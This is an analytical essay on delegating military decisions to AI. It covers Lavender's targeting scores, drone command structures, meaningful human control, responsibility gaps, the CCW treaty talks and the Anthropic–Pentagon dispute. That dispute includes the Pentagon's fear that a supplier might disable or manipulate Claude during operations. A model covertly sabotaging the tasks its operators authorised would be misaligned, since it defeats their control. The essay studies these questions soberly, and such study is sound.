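The published allegations about Israel's use of AI in Gaza raise a different problem because they concern how the software classified people. The Gospel recommends buildings and other structures as targets. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that it produced 100 targets a day in Gaza, where the army had previously produced about 50 a year. The Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that another system, Lavender, scored nearly everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant.

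The outlets' report of April 2024 relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants early in the war. One officer described spending 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that it was a man, and felt that he added nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval". That check would catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a man marked because he shared a fighter's name or used a fighter's old phone, and the officers described both of those errors.

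Before the army approved wide use of the lists, its staff reportedly checked a sample of several hundred people and found that Lavender had classified 90% of them correctly. If that rate held for all 37,000, about 3,700 were not militants. But sources said the number of people marked changed with the score the army required, so the error rate might be higher than 10% at a different setting.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. The Guardian then reported on a 2023 lecture in which an Israeli intelligence officer described using machine learning to find people who resembled known Hamas members, but said that people still made the decisions. The lecture makes the denial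 about prediction hard to accept as it stands, but it doesn't show how carefully analysts checked the results during the war.

A Washington Post investigation in December 2024 found that Israeli intelligence had once required two pieces of human-gathered evidence to confirm a Lavender prediction, but reduced this to one when the war began. The same month, The New York Times reported that an order issued on 7 October 2023 allowed officers to risk up to 20 civilians in each strike. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed. Commanders made these decisions, which could have led to many civilian deaths even if Lavender had never made a mistake. No independent audit of either system appears to be public, so the 10% error rate remains an unconfirmed claim about one internal check.

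### New commands and careers

Ukraine made drones a separate branch of its armed forces in 2024, the Unmanned Systems Forces, though many drone units remain in ordinary brigades. A separate branch can train and promote people for skills that infantry units rarely needed before, such as piloting drones, repairing them and dealing with jamming. Ukraine also gives units points for hits they can prove on video, and units can exchange the points for equipment. The Guardian reported in 2025 that officials had raised the points for killing an infantryman from six to 12. Under this form of delegation, officials check units' work by video and change their behaviour by changing the reward.

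The United States is planning a larger reorganisation. On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's 12th combatant command, according to *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026). *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each service will also set up its own component. The aim is to bring scattered drone projects under one four-star headquarters.

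Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, gives the timetable from a memo of 30 November:

- instructions to the services on robotics career fields by 4 December 2026;
- talks with Congress on the command's powers by 31 December;
- a nominee for commander by 7 January 2027;
- initial operational capability, meaning a first usable version of the command, by 1 October 2027.

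Congress must pass a law to create a new unified command, but the memo allows the defence secretary to delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't act in time. The published details cover organisation and buying equipment. They don't specify which decisions the command will give to machines, or whether a robotics career will mainly involve operating drones, maintaining them or judging when not to trust them.

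### Will people lose their skills?

If software chooses targets every day, officers may forget how to do it without help. Evidence from other professions suggests this can happen. In a 2014 experiment by Stephen Casner and colleagues, 16 airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. Their manual flying skills were mostly intact, but they had more trouble with mental tasks such as tracking their position without a map display. In a 2025 study of Polish clinics, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues found that doctors working without AI detected precancerous growths in 28% of colonoscopies before the clinics introduced AI and 22% afterwards. Other changes at the clinics might explain some of that drop.

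The military evidence is less clear. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career over two decades while the military focused on counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to fill the jobs. Maven began that year, so AI didn't cause the shortage, though it may now make the shortage harder to notice.

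Staff also gain skills from working with software. The soldiers who noticed an algorithm struggling with the weather had learned to spot a weakness in software, which no targeting officer needed to do in 2003. According to DefenseScoop, an intelligence battalion in the 82nd Airborne Division built its own AI tools in Maven for tracking personnel and equipment. But staff who can build tools still need to be able to recognise a school when they review targets. Armies could protect this older skill by regularly having staff work through targets by hand and comparing the results with the software's.

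### How many machines can one person supervise?

Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, American computer scientists, proposed a simple estimate of how many robots one person can handle:

number of robots = time a robot can work alone ÷ time it then needs from the person + 1

If a drone can search for three minutes by itself and then needs 20 seconds of attention, one operator can handle ten. If the operator needs a minute to check what each drone has found, the number falls to four. These figures assume that the drones need attention one after another. If all ten find something at once and each takes 20 seconds to check, the operator reaches the last one after three minutes, by which time the truck it found may have gone.

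Experiments suggest that people can manage large groups of robots for some tasks. Julie Adams, a roboticist at Oregon State University, and colleagues studied people commanding more than 100 ground and air robots in mock urban missions for DARPA. The commanders' estimated workload often rose above the overload threshold, but only for a few minutes at a time, and they completed their missions.

Drone strikes in the war in Ukraine usually involve more people than drones, typically three to six people per strike. Automation may eventually replace those who launch or arm the drone. The decision to attack is harder to speed up because it requires information from outside the drone. One person might therefore direct 100 drones searching a forest but properly judge only a few possible targets in that time.

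### Power over the settings

People who write targeting software or choose its settings can influence thousands of decisions without approving any of them. A source who had worked with Lavender's developers told +972 that the training data for "Hamas operative" included civil defence workers. Whoever chose those examples made the software more likely to mark similar people as operatives.

Suppliers may gain power too. In *After Banning Anthropic From Military Use, Pentagon Still Relying Heavily on It*, Tangermann reports that Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations because the company wouldn't allow some uses of its models. The military kept using Claude in Iran after the government ordered agencies to stop, which suggests it was hard to remove quickly.

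But the same dispute shows that a supplier's power is limited. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in March, and a Marine Corps officer told Janes that month that the Marines would not use Claude in Maven. Lockheed Martin told Fortune (2026) that it didn't depend on any single supplier of language models. Palantir may be harder to replace than the supplier of any one model. In March the Pentagon made Maven a formal long-term programme and, Military Times reports, pushed for all branches to adopt it by September.

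Commanders also keep a great deal of control. They decided how many civilians Israeli officers could risk, and General Michael Kurilla, who commanded the 18th Airborne Corps, judged Maven's developers by how efficient they made targeting. Software from developers told to maximise efficiency may be better at producing targets than at finding reasons to reject them. Lewis told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, "so they don't get them".

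Delegation shifts power towards whoever sets the system's goals and thresholds, who can be a general, an intelligence analyst or a contractor. A threshold is easier to change unnoticed than a written order. If someone lowers the threshold for listing targets from 0.9 to 0.8 overnight, the officer approving targets the next morning may see a longer list and assume that enemy activity has increased.

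## Who controls and who answers for a delegated decision

Suppose a contractor lowers the threshold in a targeting program, and the next morning an officer approves a strike on a farmer whom the old setting would have left off the list. The contractor, the officer, and the commander who allowed only 20 seconds per target all contributed to the farmer's death. To decide who should answer for it, an investigator has to determine how much control each of them had, because it's unfair to blame people for what they couldn't have prevented.

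### Meaningful human control

Meaningful human control is a contested standard for how much people must understand, decide and be able to stop when force is used. The phrase comes from the British campaign group Article 36, whose 2013 paper on UK policy called for meaningful human control over individual attacks. The group objected to machines that use force with no human control. It also objected to control that is not meaningful, where a person presses a button whenever a computer prompts them, without understanding what they are attacking.

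In 2016 Heather Roff and Richard Moyes, who was then running Article 36, specified what "meaningful human control" requires: predictable and reliable technology, accurate information for the user, a chance to intervene in time, and someone who is accountable. They didn't specify how much of each is enough. This vagueness helped the phrase spread, since governments that disagreed about particular weapons could all support it, but it also lets a government claim that its existing weapons already comply.

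The Pentagon's directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" rather than human control, and a commander can exercise that judgment before launch. Diplomats have combined the two terms. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists a background paper on "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

### Two conditions for control

In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control. They adapted the conditions from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which people control an action if it comes from a process that is their own and responds to reasons.

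The first condition, tracking, is that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts those reasons depend on. If the facts change so that these people would have good reason not to attack, the system shouldn't attack. The second, tracing, is that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for the results.

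Neither condition requires anyone to be watching when the weapon fires. A drone with no radio link could meet both, while a weapon that needs an officer's approval could fail them if the officer doesn't know how it picks its targets.

Suppose a captain sends a drone to attack one type of rocket launcher on a five-kilometre stretch of road between 10:00 and 10:30. The launchers threaten a nearby town, and the drone has no radio link.

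| What happens at 10:20 | What the captain would want | What the drone does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A launcher drives along the empty road | Attack | Attacks |
| A combine harvester drives along the road | Hold fire | Holds fire, if it recognises the harvester |
| A bus stops beside a launcher | Hold fire | Attacks, unless it also checks for other vehicles |
| Friendly troops capture a launcher | Hold fire | Attacks |

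The drone tracks the captain's reasons in the first case and perhaps the second. A programmer could deal with the bus by adding a rule about nearby vehicles. The captured launcher is harder to handle because it looks the same as it did before its capture.

Operating limits can make up for some of what the drone can't respond to. If friendly troops are two hours away, they won't capture a launcher by 10:30. Mission length matters for the same reason. A bus travelling at 40 kilometres an hour covers 20 kilometres in 30 minutes, so the captain has to know about traffic that far from the road. For a three-minute mission, two kilometres would be enough.

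Tracing depends on what people know about the drone. Suppose that in snow its software mistakes crane trucks for launchers. A captain who knows this and launches in snow anyway meets the tracing condition for the resulting mistake. If the manufacturer discovered the problem but left it out of the manual, the mistake traces to the manufacturer. But if nobody tested the drone in snow, perhaps nobody understood it well enough, and using it there would fail the condition.

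The account is better for identifying what is missing than for deciding whether a weapon is acceptable. It doesn't settle whose moral reasons count when a commander, a lawyer and an engineer disagree about how much risk to civilians is tolerable. Tracking is also a matter of degree. A shell can't respond to anything in flight, but few people would say gunners lack control over artillery fire.

### The responsibility-gap argument

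Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap". We normally hold makers or users responsible for a machine because they can predict and control what it does. If it goes on learning from experience, its behaviour may depend on things that neither of them chose or could foresee. Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in 2007. It can be set out in six steps:

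1. Armies may use a weapon only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. People are responsible only for what they could foresee and control.
3. When an autonomous weapon wrongly chooses to kill someone, neither its programmers nor its commander could foresee or control that choice.
4. The weapon can't be responsible either.
5. So nobody is responsible for that death.
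6. So armies may not use such weapons.

Sparrow defends the first premise by appealing to respect for the enemy. He argues that if nobody will answer for a death, the people who caused it are treating the victim as though the death hardly mattered. This argument concerns what happens after a killing, unlike the dignity argument, which concerns the moment of killing. The premise may be too strong. A shell with a faulty fuse can kill a family even if everyone involved was careful, yet few people conclude that armies must give up artillery.

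The second premise applies to blame and punishment but not to every kind of responsibility. In many countries, the owner of a dangerous animal must pay for the harm it does, even if the owner took every precaution. An army could owe compensation on the same basis.

The third premise is the most doubtful because it doesn't distinguish between foreseeing which weapons will make mistakes and foreseeing how many will. Suppose an army launches 500 drones, and tests suggest that 2% will attack the wrong target. The commander can't predict which drones will go wrong but can expect about ten mistakes, and is responsible for taking that risk. Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who aren't fully responsible for their actions and whose commanders can't fully control them. The comparison arguably weakens his argument, since we blame commanders for sending children to fight.

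Matthias's argument also fits machines that keep learning in use better than it fits most current weapons. Developers usually fix an image recogniser's settings before the weapon flies, so it behaves unexpectedly mainly in unfamiliar conditions, which testers can look for.

Few people dispute the fourth premise, since nothing done to a drone would count as punishing it. So a gap in responsibility remains, but it is narrower than the argument suggests and covers only mistakes of a kind nobody could reasonably have anticipated.

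Another responsibility gap doesn't depend on autonomy. The Minab school strike reportedly followed failures by several people, each of which may seem too small to justify blaming one person for so many deaths. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands, and using software adds its developers to the people involved.

### What the law can already do

Suppose the captain's drone kills a farmer driving a combine harvester. Command responsibility, state responsibility and product liability could each make someone answer for the death, but all three have limits.

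The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, holds commanders responsible for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. But a subordinate must have committed a crime, and a drone can't intend anything. A prosecutor could instead charge the captain directly for intentionally attacking civilians, or for launching an attack knowing that it would cause clearly excessive civilian harm. Those charges would work if the captain knew the road was full of farmers, but they wouldn't cover an honest mistake, and carelessness alone would rarely be enough. The United States, Russia and Israel haven't joined the court.

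A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even if no individual is found guilty, and it owes compensation if they break the laws of war. This suits cases in which many people each made a small mistake. But accidentally killing a civilian isn't always a breach, so if the commander took every feasible precaution, the victim's family may be owed nothing. Families usually depend on their own government to pursue the claim. After the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, Iran took the United States to the International Court of Justice. The two governments settled in 1996, nearly eight years after the attack, and the United States paid $61.8 million to the victims' families without accepting legal liability.

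Product liability would apply to the manufacturer if the drone had a defect, such as the undisclosed problem with crane trucks, but not if the drone performed as advertised and someone used it in the wrong place. American law also protects military suppliers. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled that a contractor generally isn't liable for a design flaw if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew about. Families of passengers on Flight 655 sued the US government and companies that had helped build the Aegis system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed the claims because they arose from combat.

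The hardest case for the farmer's family is when the captain was careful, the drone met its specifications and the attack was lawful. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed "war torts", under which states would pay for certain serious harms from autonomous weapons without anyone having to prove a crime. This would help with compensation, but states would have to agree to it, and it would still leave nobody to blame, which is what troubled Sparrow.

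### When the nearest person gets the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish warns of a different danger, that the wrong person will be held responsible. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a failure and so protecting the system and the organisations behind it.

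One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The operators took much of the blame, although a control room light had misled them. The light showed only that a valve had received the signal to close, not whether it had closed. The reprimand that an Army board recommended after the Patriot shootdowns fits the same pattern.

Elish's point is about how blame is shared out, and it can apply even when the operator is partly at fault. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in Arizona. Investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at a phone, that Uber's software had failed to identify Herzberg as a pedestrian, and that the company had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, but prosecutors brought no criminal charges against Uber.

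A rule that a human must approve every target could make this problem worse, because an officer could be blamed for an approval that took 20 seconds. The tracing condition offers some protection, because applying it means checking whether that officer understood the system. Armies could also record who set the threshold, how much time reviewers had and what their screens showed, so that investigators could look beyond the person who gave the final approval.

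### What states want from a treaty

The main international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties. Its protocols restrict particular weapons, including some mines and blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so one country can block a new rule.

The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) repeats its 2021 call for states to ban autonomous weapons that target people directly and to limit the rest. The ban would also cover other autonomous weapons that pose an unacceptable risk of breaking IHL, such as unpredictable ones, and the limits would extend to the situations and scale of use. The captain's drone would probably face limits rather than a ban if it attacks launchers rather than people and behaves predictably. The ICRC's main concern is that users of autonomous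 weapons often won't know exactly what they will hit, or when and where.

The ICRC cites the ban on blinding lasers as proof that states can act before a weapon spreads. But armies could give up blinding lasers without losing much, whereas a drone that resists jamming is very useful to them.

Many governments want a treaty. In September 2025 Brazil, speaking for 42 countries, said they were ready to negotiate from a draft that the CCW's expert group was developing. According to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), more than 70 states now hold this view. Jurist reports that the supporters, led by Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama, don't think existing law was designed for automated targeting.

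The United States prefers voluntary norms to treaty prohibitions. Russia argues that IHL already governs these weapons, and that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Russia is right that existing law covers every attack, but that law doesn't specify how long a weapon may search by itself or how large an area it may cover. A treaty could set those limits, though choosing them would be difficult because a 30-minute search may be harmless over open sea but reckless over a town.

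The Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems has made some progress on definitions. Its draft *Rolling text* (2025) provisionally describes such a weapon as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. That could include targeting software as well as the drone it directs, whereas the Pentagon's definition leaves unclear whether the software counts. It probably wouldn't include Maven as long as a person approves each target.

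### The Geneva conference of November 2026

In August 2026 the UN secretary-general and the president of the ICRC jointly called for binding rules. They described the CCW's November review conference as "the clearest path available", according to ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*. The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, according to a UN transcript. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes that report as heavily watered down.

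Russia blocked the agenda on the conference's opening day. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states supported a one-year deadline. Midway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98 states in favour. Jurist describes the same 98 more weakly, as "supporting or open to" negotiating an instrument.

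Løvold recounts that on the last night the majority first gave up its demand for a protocol and accepted an "instrument" with binding and non-binding parts. At about two in the morning, the draft still said that states would negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to the word "negotiate". Both had been removed by half past three.

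On 21 November 2026, states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The expert group will work on it in 2027 and 2028 and recommend whether it should be binding. The Singaporean broadcaster CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) also lists Israel among the countries whose opposition weakened the agreement.

In 2021, states told the group to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (UN, 2022). In 2023, they asked it to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" (UN, 2025), and the group has now moved on to a whole instrument. This progression gives some support to the Swiss government, which called the result a significant step forward. The ICRC, however, said it regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

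The new mandate allows the group to write a text in the form of a treaty, but adopting it as one would again require consensus, so the United States or Russia could still block it in 2028. Supporters could negotiate elsewhere, as states did for the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, which went ahead without the United States, Russia or China. Many other countries destroyed their stockpiles, but Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided in 2025 to leave the treaty because of the threat from Russia. Members of a treaty on autonomous weapons might face the same pressure to leave if they feared a country that hadn't joined.

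### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A company that supplies software can also try to control how an army uses it. US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Anthropic's terms for Pentagon users always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

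In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, given how serious a mistake could be. The company also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

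At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called these concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he threatened to designate the company a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. Alternatively, he would treat Claude as essential and use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply it without the restrictions.

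Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with it. In a Pentagon memo, Under Secretary Emil Michael argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation and that it had demanded an approval role in operational decisions. He later explained the second claim by saying that Anthropic had told the Pentagon in December that it would have to call the company in real time for permission to make an exception to one of the two restrictions.

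The Pentagon's best argument is that waiting for a company to answer the phone could be dangerous in combat. But Anthropic gave unrebutted evidence that it can't see the Pentagon's prompts and can't change or shut down a model after deployment. Its restrictions were contract terms that it had no technical means to enforce.

Under the tracing condition, each side had part of what control requires. Anthropic knew a great deal about how Claude fails but wouldn't have seen the attack. Pentagon officials would have had the authority, as well as information about the target, but might have known less about the model. The Pentagon does, however, test each new Claude model before using it.

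AFPI, a policy institute that supported the government in court, argues that officials accountable to the public should define the terms of war, and that a supplier shouldn't be able to veto lawful operations. Elected governments do have a better claim than companies to decide how a country fights. But lawfulness is a weak limit, because neither US policy nor international law bans fully autonomous weapons as such. Permission for all lawful uses could therefore include them, and the states meeting in Geneva have yet to agree on stricter rules.

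Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism, denied it a fair process and broken procurement law. Lin noted that the government now accepted that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

In the other case, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 against Anthropic on 25 September, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that the company might manipulate Claude's design to stop it performing tasks the Pentagon considered authorised. The Pentagon could still have this worry despite the evidence about deployed models, because Anthropic trains the next version. The ruling allows the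 Pentagon to keep removing Claude from its systems and to bar its use in Defense Department work.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed as ongoing in November. The company argues that the decision exposes American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Even if Anthropic wins, the Pentagon won't have to accept its restrictions, because Lin's ruling leaves the department free to choose its suppliers and it could buy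 a model without them.
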